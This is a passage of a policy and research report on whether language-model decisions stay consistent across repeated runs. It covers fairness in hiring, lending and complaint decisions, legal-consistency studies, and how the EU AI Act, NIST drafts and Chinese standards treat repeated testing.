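How a study counts verdicts in the wrong format can have a large effect on its flip rate. After Weng and colleagues reworded the policy, Gemini 3 Flash often returned such verdicts. Its excess flip rate was 7.6% when they ignored those cases and 26.6% when they counted each one as a flip.

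## Whether inconsistent decisions are unfair

Suppose two people with identical qualifications apply to a company that screens applicants with a language model, and the model would select each of them on 50% of runs. If the company runs the model once per person, there is a 50% chance that one of them gets an interview and the other doesn't. If every applicant has the same 50% chance of selection, the company will select about half of the men and half of the women, so comparing the two groups' selection rates would not reveal a problem.

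Bias against a group means that its members have worse chances than equally qualified people outside it. Arbitrariness towards a person means that the result depends on something irrelevant to the case, such as the random numbers that the software happened to draw. A system can have either problem without the other:

| How the system selects | Group A selected | Group B selected | Chance that two identical members of one group get different results |
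|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 50% chance | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The better-qualified half of each group always succeeds | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Members of A have a 60% chance, members of B 40% | 60% | 40% | 48% |
| The better-qualified half of A always succeeds, nobody in B does | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A consistency requirement would accept the system that never selects anyone from group B, and reject the one that gives everybody a 50% chance.

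### Similar people and similar chances

The idea that similar people deserve similar treatment seems to favour consistent outputs. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned it into a mathematical rule that doesn't. They use a number d(x, y), from 0 to 1, for how much two applicants differ in ways that matter to the decision. The system gives each applicant x a set of probabilities M(x), one for each possible outcome, and the rule is

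D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, the simplest version of D is the difference between the two chances of selection. If two applicants differ by 0.05, their chances may differ by at most five percentage points.

The rule therefore requires identical applicants to have the same chance, though their results may differ. The two applicants who each have a 50% chance satisfy it. A strict cutoff can violate it, because two applicants who differ by only 0.05 may fall on opposite sides and have chances of 100% and 0%.

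A system can also follow the rule and still be of little use. Dwork and colleagues point out that a system can always comply by giving everyone the same chances, so they look for the most useful system among those that comply. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) reports that, in tests on 32 real credit applications, two configurations did respectably on an overall measure while giving almost every application the same answer.

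Equal selection rates for groups do not guarantee fairness. A company could interview the same share of two groups but deliberately choose weak candidates from one of them, then use those candidates' failure as a reason not to hire from that group.

The hardest part is deciding how different two applicants are, and Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator could set the measure. An auditor of a language model can avoid much of this difficulty by starting with two wordings of the same application, which should be treated as having no difference. But as with the loan applicant's postcode, the auditor would need to run each wording many times to tell whether the applicant's chances differ between them.

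### When an arbitrary decision is wrong

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. In their view, an employer's decision is arbitrary when it doesn't serve the employer's own aims. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces will miss good workers, but has no duty to the rejected applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. They accept that an employer who advertises one set of criteria and uses another may wrong people who relied on the advertisement, and that rejecting someone because of her race is wrong whether or not it is arbitrary.

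Creel and Hellman respond to the demand for treating like cases alike by arguing that people are alike only relative to some purpose. In their view, a tool that selects one of two equally good workers and misses the other is just less effective than it could be. This reply is less convincing for language models. Creel and Hellman assumed that an algorithm always gives the same result for the same input, so an applicant could complain only about the content of the rule. A language model may not apply the same rule to two applicants. Their argument also concerns employers and lenders, who are free to choose their own criteria, whereas a court or a benefits office has to apply criteria set by law.

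Creel and Hellman think arbitrariness becomes a serious moral problem when many organisations use one system, because it can shut the same person out of a whole area of life. This argument can count against perfect stability. If many employers use one perfectly stable model, they all wrongly reject the same qualified people, as the five employers with one ranking turned away the same applicants in the earlier example. If the results varied between runs, the employers might make just as many wrong rejections, but they would spread them over more people.

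Different models can also concentrate rejections on the same people if they agree with one another. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, gave ten open models 760 pairs of fictional applicants and asked which applicant in each pair should get an interview. They varied one applicant's apparent race, sex and age, and ran every variation 20 times. The base models, which have learned only to continue text, unanimously rejected the varied applicant in 5.6% of cases. The post-trained models, which were trained further to be useful assistants, did so in 17.3%. The post-trained rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% between demographic groups, mainly because post-training made most of the models less likely to choose older applicants.

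Not all of that exclusion is unfair. Post-training also made the models better at choosing applicants by their qualifications, and one applicant in every pair has to lose. If all ten models perfectly identified the better candidate, they would jointly reject about half of the varied applicants. The differences between age groups are harder to defend, because each applicant's job history and skills stayed the same when the age changed. All the models had 35 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may behave differently.

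### Arbitrariness that repeated runs can't reveal

A model can give the same answer about a person on every run even though training it on a different sample of the data could easily have reversed that answer. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 simple statistical models on different samples of COMPAS, a set of records used to predict whether American defendants will reoffend. All 100 models predicted that one person would reoffend, and they split evenly on another. Each model would always repeat its prediction for the second person, but that prediction depended on the model's training sample.

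Cooper and colleagues measure this with self-consistency, the share of pairs of models that agree about a person. If B₀ of B models predict one outcome and B₁ predict the other, it is

1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

A self-consistency of 1 means all the models agree, and a value near 0.5 means they split almost evenly. With 101 models of a more complex type, about half of the people in the COMPAS data had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. A value of 0.7 corresponds to a split of about 82 to 18. Average error rates were still fairly similar across racial groups.

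One proposed remedy is for the system to make no prediction when self-consistency falls below a set level, such as 0.75, and to leave those cases to another process. On a standard set of census data, a group of models that did this had an error rate of about 8% on the cases it decided, compared with 17% for individual models. Close to 40% of the predictions it withheld would have been wrong. However, a system that withholds predictions may decide far fewer cases. Almost half of the people in the COMPAS data would have had a self-consistency below 0.75.

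Nobody can retrain a commercial language model 100 times to check one loan decision. An organisation could instead compare several models or versions, but their agreement would be weaker evidence because they may share training data and so make the same mistakes.

### Legal questions asked repeatedly

In *The Lawyer That Never Thinks*, Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring stability with a Test-Retest Consistency Score, the proportion of identical responses across repeated trials. They asked six models, including GPT-4, questions from the American bar exam and classic puzzles about logic and probability. Each model answered every question 12 times over 30 days.

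GPT-4 scored 1.00 on some legal questions, but 0.50 on puzzles about how likely a person is to have a disease after a positive test. In one such puzzle, where the correct answer is about 3%, a Llama model answered 85% and then 5%, while GPT-4 answered 25% and then 26%. GPT-4 was much more consistent, but both of its answers were further from the correct one than Llama's second answer.

The definition allows more than one calculation. If a model gives one answer nine times and another three times, 75% of its responses match the most common answer, but only 59% of the possible pairs match. A rule based on the score would have to specify which calculation to use. Alsagheer and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation, which compares variation between questions with variation between repeated answers. GPT-4's was only 0.42 across the legal questions. They take this as a sign that its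 reasoning doesn't generalise, but the correlation, like the dependability coefficient, can also be low because the questions differ little. Neither measure shows whether the model treats people fairly, because the questions had right answers and the model's responses weren't used to make decisions about anyone.

Open-ended legal work produced much more variation in the study behind *What 12,000 Tests Reveal About AI and Legal Consistency*, an article that the National Law Review published in December 2025. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic did each task 1,000 times, under settings meant to make their answers as consistent as possible. Two answers counted as consistent only if they reached the same conclusion for the same reasons:

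| Task | Consistency on complex versions | Consistency on simpler versions |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice legal knowledge | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Applying law to new facts | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Finding relevant authorities | Below 26% | 21–75% |

These figures overstate how often two clients would get different verdicts, because answers with the same conclusion but different reasons also count as inconsistent. The 12,000 runs, at 1,000 per task, also cover only a few tasks per model, so the ranges may not apply to legal questions in general.

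*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) examines verdicts directly and uses far more questions. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, had to say which side should win in each of 500 disputes from real cases. They sometimes named different winners when given the identical question at temperature zero.

Human judges disagree too. The National Law Review article cites a study of American federal courts in 1986–87, in which the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. That figure compares different judges, so it corresponds to the difference between two models, not between two runs of one model. It also compares averages, and two judges with the same average could still disagree about many individual defendants. Wang and Wang's financial tests compared models with human experts more directly,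 and the models were more often consistent.

The article argues that human inconsistency tends to follow patterns, such as a judge's political views, while a model's inconsistency is mostly random noise. This randomness doesn't make the model less fair than a human judge, since a pattern may repeatedly put the same people at a disadvantage. But a defendant's lawyer can look for a pattern and challenge it, which may not be possible with random noise.

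### Who gets the money, and who gets the interview

The clearest recent test of both group bias and individual arbitrariness used consumer complaints. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two models rewrite 1,000 complaints about American financial companies in 36 styles and told them to keep every fact. The styles suggested writers of different ages, education, social status and places of residence. Three systems then decided whether each complainant should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

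Older, better-educated and higher-status writers did slightly better, but every difference between groups in the share getting money was below half a percentage point. Individual results varied more:

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Versions that got money | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| Chance that two versions of one complaint differ on money | 3.8% | 6.3% |
| Complaints with mixed results over the 36 versions | 14.6% | 22.9% |
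| Chance that a version that got money would lose it in another style | 22% | 28% |

The last row follows from the first two. In half of the 3.8% of pairs that disagree, or 1.9% of all pairs, the first version gets money and the second doesn't, and 1.9% is 22% of 8.6%. A disagreement rate of 3.8% sounds low mainly because few complaints get money at all. People whose complaint succeeds have a 22% chance of losing the money if the style changes.

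Some of the rewrites may have changed the facts. Two other AI models checked a sample and flagged material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of the rewrites. Leaving out the flagged versions lowered GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate only from 5.0% to 4.7% on the complaints in that sample. Part of the disagreement also came from variation between runs, since GPT-4o-mini chose a different type of remedy 2.8% of the time when it judged identical texts again a few days later.

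Priest then tested a remedy for bias by rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its social-status gap by 87%, although it reversed two gaps in another system. The rewriting did not clearly make individual decisions more stable. A company could therefore remove most of the bias from its complaints system while individual outcomes still depended partly on chance.

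Recent hiring tests also found little bias by name, but they did find that the order of candidates affected the results. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five current models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and hospital patients whose names suggested different races and sexes. None of the 36 planned comparisons with white applicants showed a clear difference. The first candidate in a list of four gained an average of 0.11 places in the ranking, about twice the largest effect of a name on the same measure, though the difference could be due to chance. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found little or no name bias in four models, but the order of two résumés significantly affected which one a model preferred.

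The order of options in a prompt can affect a model's output in a way that is arbitrary but perfectly stable. If a model always favours the first candidate and the employer always lists candidates alphabetically, people with names late in the alphabet will be at a disadvantage every time. Repeating the same prompt would not reveal the problem, but shuffling the list would.

Totals can also hide changes that matter to individuals. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 sorted 1,131 research records twice under the same conditions. It kept 493 the first time and 509 the second, but the decision changed for 94 records. If the records had been job applicants, 39 people would have lost their place on the shortlist in the second run and 55 others would have gained one.

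### What a bias audit can miss

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them for bias every year. For a tool that selects or rejects applicants, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

The law requires employers to publish the results but doesn't set a minimum ratio. People often compare the ratio with the four-fifths rule, an American employment guideline that treats a ratio below 80% as a warning of discrimination. Priest notes that, under the rule, smaller differences may also be discriminatory.

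The ratio between two groups' selection rates is unreliable when there are few applicants. If groups A and B each have 100 applicants and everyone has a 20% chance of selection, group A's rate will be less than 80% of group B's on about 21% of runs. The reverse is equally likely, so about 42% of runs will produce a warning against a model that treats the groups identically. With 1,000 applicants in each group, group A's rate will be less than 80% of group B's on less than 1% of runs.

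Small audits can miss real bias for the same reason. Suppose group A's applicants have a 14% chance of being selected and group B's have a 20% chance, a true ratio of 70%. In an audit of 100 applicants from each group, group A's observed selection rate will be at least 80% of group B's about a third of the time.

Running the same applications through a model again does not increase the number of applicants in an audit. Suppose a model selects 15 of 100 applicants from group A and 22 of 100 from group B. If both groups had the same chance of selection, a difference at least this large would occur about 20% of the time. The auditor then runs the same 200 applications ten times and gets the same decisions every time. Counting these as 2,000 separate applicants would put the chance of such a difference below 1 in 10,000, even though the audit still covers only 200 people.

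Bone and colleagues sent 121,600 requests to each model, but when calculating margins of error, they correctly treated all the results from one pair of applicants as related. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests but used only 12 basic applications in each field, so they say their results may not generalise well to other applications. They also acknowledge that their limits on the possible size of any bias do not account for variation between runs.

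An auditor can still use repeated runs to estimate how likely the model was to select these particular applicants. If every applicant has a 20% chance of selection on every run, averaging ten runs lowers the chance of a false warning that group A's selection rate is below 80% of the other group's from 21% to below 1%. But the applicants received the result of only one run, so an audit should report the selection rates from the employer's actual decisions separately from the average over repeated runs. It should also prevent the employer from choosing which run to report. Each run has a 42% chance of a warning about either group, but an employer who could choose among three runs would have about a 92% chance of finding one without a warning.

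Repeated runs can also show that decisions are more arbitrary for one group than for another. Two groups may both have a selection rate of 20%, but in one the same well-qualified 20% are always selected, while in the other everyone has a 20% chance. The impact ratio would be 100%, even though qualifications have no effect in the second group. Cooper and colleagues found a milder difference of this kind in the census data, where predictions about men were more arbitrary than predictions about women.

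Selection rates may not be enough to measure bias. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) tested five models on salary estimates, suggested job titles and written reasons for the same candidates, in a design with about 1.49 million requests. The measures of bias did not agree, so an audit of one output can't show that the others are fair.

### Choosing a fairer remedy

Stable decisions are fairer when anyone who meets set criteria is entitled to something. If a bank has overcharged two customers in the same way, both should get their money back, and refusing one does not help the other. But the stability has to come from applying the criteria correctly. Fixing the seed would only make one random result permanent. Taking the majority of five runs would not help someone with a 50% chance on each run, because the majority would also favour them only half the time.

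Human review makes more sense when the runs disagree and a person could find out more, for example by asking an applicant to explain a gap in her employment record. It is expensive if many cases are uncertain. In Priest's test, 22.9% of the complaints that GPT-5-mini decided had mixed results and would have needed review. Finding them would have required running every complaint in 36 styles.

Reviewers can also be biased or inconsistent. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment on résumé screening in which a model's biased recommendations changed reviewers' decisions. A reviewer who assesses the application before seeing the model's answer is a more independent check. The organisation should also monitor who gets sent for review, since uncertain cases may be more common in some groups and review can mean a longer wait.

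An open lottery is fairer when there are too few places and neither the criteria nor a review can separate the remaining candidates. Suppose the two applicants from the beginning are competing for the last interview, and a reviewer finds no relevant difference between them. The employer should tell them it will draw lots, and should record the draw. Each still has a 50% chance, but both know the odds and can check that the employer kept to them.

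## What laws and official guidance ask for now

The EU's AI Act will soon require high-risk AI systems to perform consistently. Under Article 15, they must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must ensure that it meets these requirements. High-risk systems fall into two main groups. The first is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The second includes many AI safety components in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

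### Two readings of "consistently"

The more natural reading is that a system's level of performance must stay consistent over time. "In those respects" refers back to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which are properties of the whole system. An accuracy of 90%, for example, can only describe many decisions taken together. "Throughout their lifecycle" suggests comparing the system at launch with the system months or years later, rather than comparing two runs a minute apart. Providers must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, which gives a customer or regulator a figure to compare with later results. *Recital 74* of the EU AI Act, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, also links consistent performance to the lifecycle.

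Suppose a loan system is 90% accurate both at launch and a year later, but reverses its decision on some applications when someone runs them again. On this reading, it could comply. Each version of a second system always gives the same decision on the same application, but an update lowers the system's accuracy from 90% to 80%. The second system would probably not comply.

Article 15 also covers systems that continue to learn after sale, whose answers ought to change. Providers have to stop biased outputs from feeding back into what such a system learns, but they don't have to keep its outputs fixed. So "consistently" probably doesn't mean that outputs must be identical.

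The opposing reading relies on another paragraph of the same article, which requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" inside the system or around it, especially when it deals with people. An applicant whose loan the system rejected on one run and approved on the next could argue that this is an inconsistency within the system. If the decision changed because she phrased something differently, she could also cite the reference to dealing with people. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the Act, gives her some support. Its introduction lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address, separately from poor accuracy and poor robustness. If unpredictability is a separate risk, a stable average may not be enough to comply.

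But a system can be resilient to inconsistencies without being free of them. Article 15 mentions redundancy, backup plans and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. For a language model, taking the majority of several runs would be a form of redundancy, and sending split decisions to a person would be a fail-safe. The provision may therefore require a provider to find out how often its system contradicts itself and to deal with the cases that matter. That would be a much weaker duty than producing identical outputs. No court has had to choose between the readings, because the article doesn't apply yet.

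On either reading, Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, maximum flip rate or number of runs. It also doesn't explicitly require a margin of error for the declared accuracy, which makes the lifecycle reading hard to enforce. Suppose a provider measures an accuracy of 90% on 500 cases and, a year later, 87% on 500 new ones. Even if nothing had changed, a fall at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, so the second result would be fairly weak evidence of a decline. To prove a decline, a regulator would need larger tests, or repeated runs of the same cases before and after the change.

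### Later dates and missing standards

The 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 15. They will apply to the uses listed in Annex III from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, and to the products covered by Annex I from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2, 2027.

Lawmakers gave the late arrival of technical standards as a main reason. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A standard on accuracy and robustness would be the obvious place for a test procedure, including the number of prompts and runs. In June 2026 the standards were still late, and so were the common specifications and guidance that could have been used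 instead.

Article 15 largely leaves measurement to others. It requires the Commission to "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, together with organisations such as metrology authorities, the bodies responsible for accurate measurement. Recital 74 mentions EU laws on weighing and measuring instruments. One of them, Directive 2014/32/EU, explicitly requires repeatability from instruments such as electricity meters. Repeated measurements of the same quantity under the same conditions must agree closely, with differences that are small compared with the largest error the law permits. The directive also limits the error itself, so a meter that was always wrong by the same large amount would fail. Article 15 does not extend this rule to AI systems, but the directive shows that European law can define repeatability precisely when a measurement has an agreed correct value.

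The Commission also has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which could settle what "consistently" means. By September 2, 2027, it must publish guidance and a voluntary template for post-market monitoring plans, in which providers set out how they will track a system after sale. If Article 15 is about performance over the lifecycle, that template may affect repeated testing more than the article itself does.

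Systems already on the market before the relevant date have to meet the high-risk requirements only once their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change. For a product built on a language model, when the requirements apply will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. Chauvin and colleagues found signs that providers sometimes change models without announcing it, so the company selling the product might not know that its model had changed.

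### A ban that depends on a reproducible outcome

One binding European rule already uses the idea of reproducibility. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned certain AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It mainly concerns image and video generators but can also apply to a chatbot that makes pictures.

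A provider may not sell a system intended for this purpose. The ban also covers any other system whose design or abilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, if the system also lacks adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it.

The amendment does not specify how many attempts should be used to decide whether an outcome is reproducible. A strict reading would require the same request to produce the banned material nearly every time. A looser reading would only require that an investigator could obtain it again with reasonable effort. The two readings can lead to very different results for systems whose outputs vary between runs. If a request succeeds on 5% of attempts, 60 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Under the strict reading, the provider could use this inconsistency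 as a defence, even though a persistent user would almost certainly get the image.

The looser reading fits the purpose of the ban better. According to the introduction to the amendment, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood of generating it. Providers have to take foreseeable misuse into account, and asking again after a refusal is among the most foreseeable kinds. The likelihood of generating such material is a failure rate, so this standard comes close to the approach of limiting failures, except that the law doesn't specify how low the rate must be. To demonstrate a low likelihood, a provider would need to run risky requests many times, though no provision expressly requires it.

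### The code for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act treats developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately from companies that build high-risk systems on them. Model developers can sign a Code of Practice that describes how to meet their duties under the Act. Appendix 3 of the code's Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guidance document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes.

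Internal validity means a result is sound for the conditions of the test, and external validity means it also holds outside them. A test is reproducible if someone else can repeat it under the same conditions and get consistent results. The requirement applies to the evaluation, so the model's individual answers may vary. Two large tests can still agree closely, as in the earlier example of a model with a 1% failure rate.

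Small tests are less reproducible, however carefully the tester documents them. If a model fails independently on 5% of prompts and two evaluators each try 50 new prompts once, each evaluator has an 8% chance of finding no failures and a 10% chance of finding five or more. One could therefore report no failures and the other a failure rate of at least 10%, even if neither made a mistake. Developers who take a demand for reproducibility seriously will tend to use more prompts and more runs, but the code doesn't specify how many of either.

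Signing the code is voluntary. The European Union's lawmakers say such codes have "limited legal effect", because following one doesn't create a presumption of conformity. Developers can still show how they comply with the Act by relying on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate.

### The American draft

The closest equivalent in the United States is NIST AI 800-2, the draft guide that the Princeton researchers commented on. NIST announced it on January 30, 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until March 31. The draft's practices are voluntary, and NIST wrote them mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems, including developers, companies that deploy the systems and outside testers.

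The draft's scoring settings include the number of trials (what this report calls runs of one prompt) per test item. The draft treats this number mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, as the comment from Princeton University noted. It also separates variation from the model's random sampling (within-prompt variance) from variation due to the choice of test items (between-prompt variance). It suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for individual items as well as totals. For high-stakes risks, it says they may want to measure the best or worst behaviour instead of the average, which it classes as an emerging practice.

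An evaluator who followed all of this advice would probably notice an unstable model. But the advice covers how to choose and report the number of trials without setting a minimum, so an evaluator with a small budget could run only one. In NIST's companion report on statistics, Keller and colleagues explain how more trials add precision, but they don't set a minimum either.

NIST's older AI Risk Management Framework, also voluntary, uses the engineering definition of reliability, under which an item must "perform as required, without failure". That definition fits a limit on failure rates better than it fits a consistency requirement.

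NIST does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-2. A list of updates from NIST's AI centre in early December 2026 doesn't include one. The list is weak evidence, since it leaves out the draft as well, but the international network's July 2026 document also links to the draft. A final version could appear under another number. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on November 24, invites comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft numbered SP 2400-801, which belongs to a different series. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the current administration's term for AI, and uplift is the extra ability that people gain from using it.)

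Voluntary practices can still become binding through government contracts. NIST's AI centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI at the purchasing stage. A contract could require a supplier to follow NIST's practices, but that requirement would not set the number of runs if the practices leave it open.

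The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is voluntary too. According to Reuters, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. It is too early to tell whether those standards will mention repeated runs. They may not cover model testing in detail, since an auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety procedures without running the model.

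### Advice from the international network

The guidance document that mentions the European code comes from institutes in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, together with the EU. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as the first best-practice guidance from the institutes' network and says it was completed at a July meeting in Seoul. The guidance is non-binding advice for independent evaluators.

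The international network gives clearer advice on repetition than the European texts. It advises evaluators to run each item several times, both to reduce uncertainty and to measure how much the answers vary. They should weigh the number of runs against their budget, record their choice, and consider a small trial first to limit costs. They also need to balance cost against statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real difference, when choosing the number of test items. The network sets no minimum number of runs or items.

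Much of the network's other advice matches the evidence on why results vary. It warns that outputs differ even at temperature zero, for example because of batching, and that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. It advises evaluators to keep full logs of model answers and grader decisions, check automated graders against human judgements, and report a margin of error.

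Evaluators should also choose a way of combining runs that fits the purpose of the test. If a model completes a task on three runs out of ten, an evaluator could accurately report a 30% average success rate, a failure based on the majority of runs, or a success because at least one run succeeded. The network asks evaluators to document which method they used, and suggests worst-case figures for assessing risk.

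The network recommends that evaluators who adjust their prompts to get the best out of a model do so on separate items from those they use for the final result. This could make repetition less useful than it looks, because fewer items are left for the final evaluation. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final evaluation. In the earlier example with 500 prompts and a 5% failure rate, an 80% share for tuning would leave 100 prompts. Running each of those five times would take as many runs as running all 500 once, but the standard error of the estimated failure rate for prompts of that kind in general would be about 1.9 percentage points instead of 0.97. The network adds that the percentages are only a rule of thumb, and that an evaluator with many items can tune on a smaller share.

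A bigger limitation is what the guidance leaves out. It covers automated tests, largely of what models can do, and excludes the following:

- refusal tests and other attempts to get past a model's safeguards
- tests of agents, although many of the practices apply to them as well
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way

Variation between runs may matter most in these tests. In a capability test, evaluators often want to know the most a model can do, and they may even reword prompts to reduce refusals. An occasional success shows that the model has the ability. In a refusal test, an occasional harmful answer is the failure that evaluators are looking for. A propensity test measures how likely a behaviour is, and one run per prompt can't show whether a tendency is spread across many prompts or confined to a few.

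Earlier evidence supports this. Larsen's refusal tests and the workplace test by Li and colleagues both found models that were safe on some runs and unsafe on others. For agents, the network refers evaluators to other work, including the study by Rabanser and colleagues and the NIST draft. The network may cover the excluded tests in later publications.

### Pass rates in China

Chinese standards for generative AI rely much more on numbers. TC260-003, a technical document that China's national cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, set out tests for public chatbots and similar services. Providers had to draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a similar sample that it should answer.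 GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended rather than mandatory national standard, was developed from this document and took effect in November 2025.

The 2024 thresholds limit how often a model may fail and, separately, how often it may refuse. A model that gave the same unacceptable answer every time would not score better for being consistent. The required sample sizes are numbers of questions, so a provider could meet them by asking each question once.

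With 1,000 questions, one answer each gives a fairly good estimate of the average. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers was 89% would have about a 17% chance of reaching 90%. If its provider could draw three separate samples and submit the best, the chance would rise to about 43%. One answer per question also can't show whether the same questions fail every time, which affects how easily someone who keeps asking can get a harmful answer.

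### Where the texts leave a gap

The main texts compare as follows:

| Text | Binding? | Whom it covers | What it requires or advises on repetition | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | Consistent performance over the lifecycle, with no stated number of tests | None |
| AI Act, ban on intimate images and child abuse material | Yes, since December 2, 2026 | Providers, and those who use a system for this purpose | For systems with another purpose, the harmful outcome must be "reproducible", with no stated number of attempts | None |
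| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, with limited legal effect | Developers of general-purpose models who sign it | Evaluations must be reproducible | No number of runs |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | No | Organisations that evaluate AI systems | Evaluators choose the number of trials per item | None |
| White House accord | No | Companies that signed it | Standards for internal controls due in January 2027 | None yet |
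| International network's guidance | No | Independent evaluators | Several runs per item in capability tests, as the budget allows | No minimum |
| China's TC260-003 (2024) | Basis for a recommended national standard | Providers of public generative AI services | Minimum numbers of questions, with no repeated runs | 90% acceptable answers; at least 95% and at most 5% refusals |

The texts that bind companies don't specify how many times to run a test, and the clearest advice to repeat runs is voluntary and mostly concerns tests of what models can do. New York City's hiring law, for example, requires annual audits but doesn't require them to include more than one run of each application. A developer can therefore test a model's refusals with one run per prompt without clearly breaching any of these texts, and a regulator who considers that inadequate has no official minimum to enforce.

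## What a repeated-measurement rule could require

Regulators could close this gap with one or more of five rules. One would only require developers to report how they tested, and the other four would set a standard for the system or the test.

| Rule | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the number of runs and the margin of error | Claims that rest on one lucky run | Unsafe systems with good paperwork | Staff time and storage for logs | Anyone who can read the logs |
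| Run every prompt a minimum number of times | Test prompts that fail only on some runs | Failures on prompts outside the test | A multiple of the cost of one run | An auditor with the logs |
| Keep the upper confidence limit on the failure rate below a set level | Systems that fail too often, whether or not they are consistent | Kinds of prompt that the test leaves out | Hundreds of different prompts, and people to check the answers | An independent tester with private prompts |
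| Set an agreement threshold for a named decision | Decisions that depend on chance or wording | Decisions that are wrong every time | At least two runs per case | An auditor with access to the system |
| Retest after a model update | Systems that get worse after approval | Changes that nobody announces | The original test again, each time | The provider, or an outsider who monitors the service |

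Requiring disclosure of repeated test results would be the cheapest rule, and it would help buyers. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that performance on the customer service test τ-bench can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent has to succeed on all of eight runs. A buyer who saw only the first figure couldn't infer the second. Publishing full records would also save money, because developers, academics and auditors often pay for the same tests separately. But disclosure alone wouldn't keep an unsafe system off the market.

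A minimum number of runs is easy to write into law and to check, but no single number suits every test. In simulations by Żatuchin, five runs per prompt gave only a 15% to 19% chance of detecting a large difference between two sets of answers, and reaching an 80% chance took 15 to 25 runs. One or two runs were enough to tell 250 different questions apart. His data cover only brand recommendations, but the number of runs needed probably varies at least as much across other tests. A minimum could also lead developers to repeat a few prompts many times when new prompts would usually reduce the error more.

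The European Commission's Joint Research Centre report *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* accepts that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system. It suggests that standards should instead make providers show that the measures and thresholds they choose are appropriate. A rule on repeated runs could similarly require providers to do a small pilot test and justify in writing the number of runs they choose.

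A ceiling on the upper confidence limit for the failure rate is the best basis for a refusal test, because it limits the harm itself. It also rewards developers for testing more. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is about 1% after 300 runs without a failure. Five failures in 1,000 runs give a limit of about 1.05%, which would narrowly miss a 1% standard. Fifty failures in 10,000 runs are the same proportion, but the limit is about 0.63%.

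An agreement threshold is more useful for decisions about loans, jobs and benefits, where experts may not agree on the right decision. It isn't enough by itself, because a system that rejects every applicant would give the same result every time.

Retesting after a model update depends on somebody noticing the update. Żatuchin recommends comparing results from separate periods even when the provider promises the same model version, because the serving software can change. A regulator could use the hourly one-letter queries that Chauvin and colleagues used to decide when a full retest is worth paying for.

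### No failures in 300 runs

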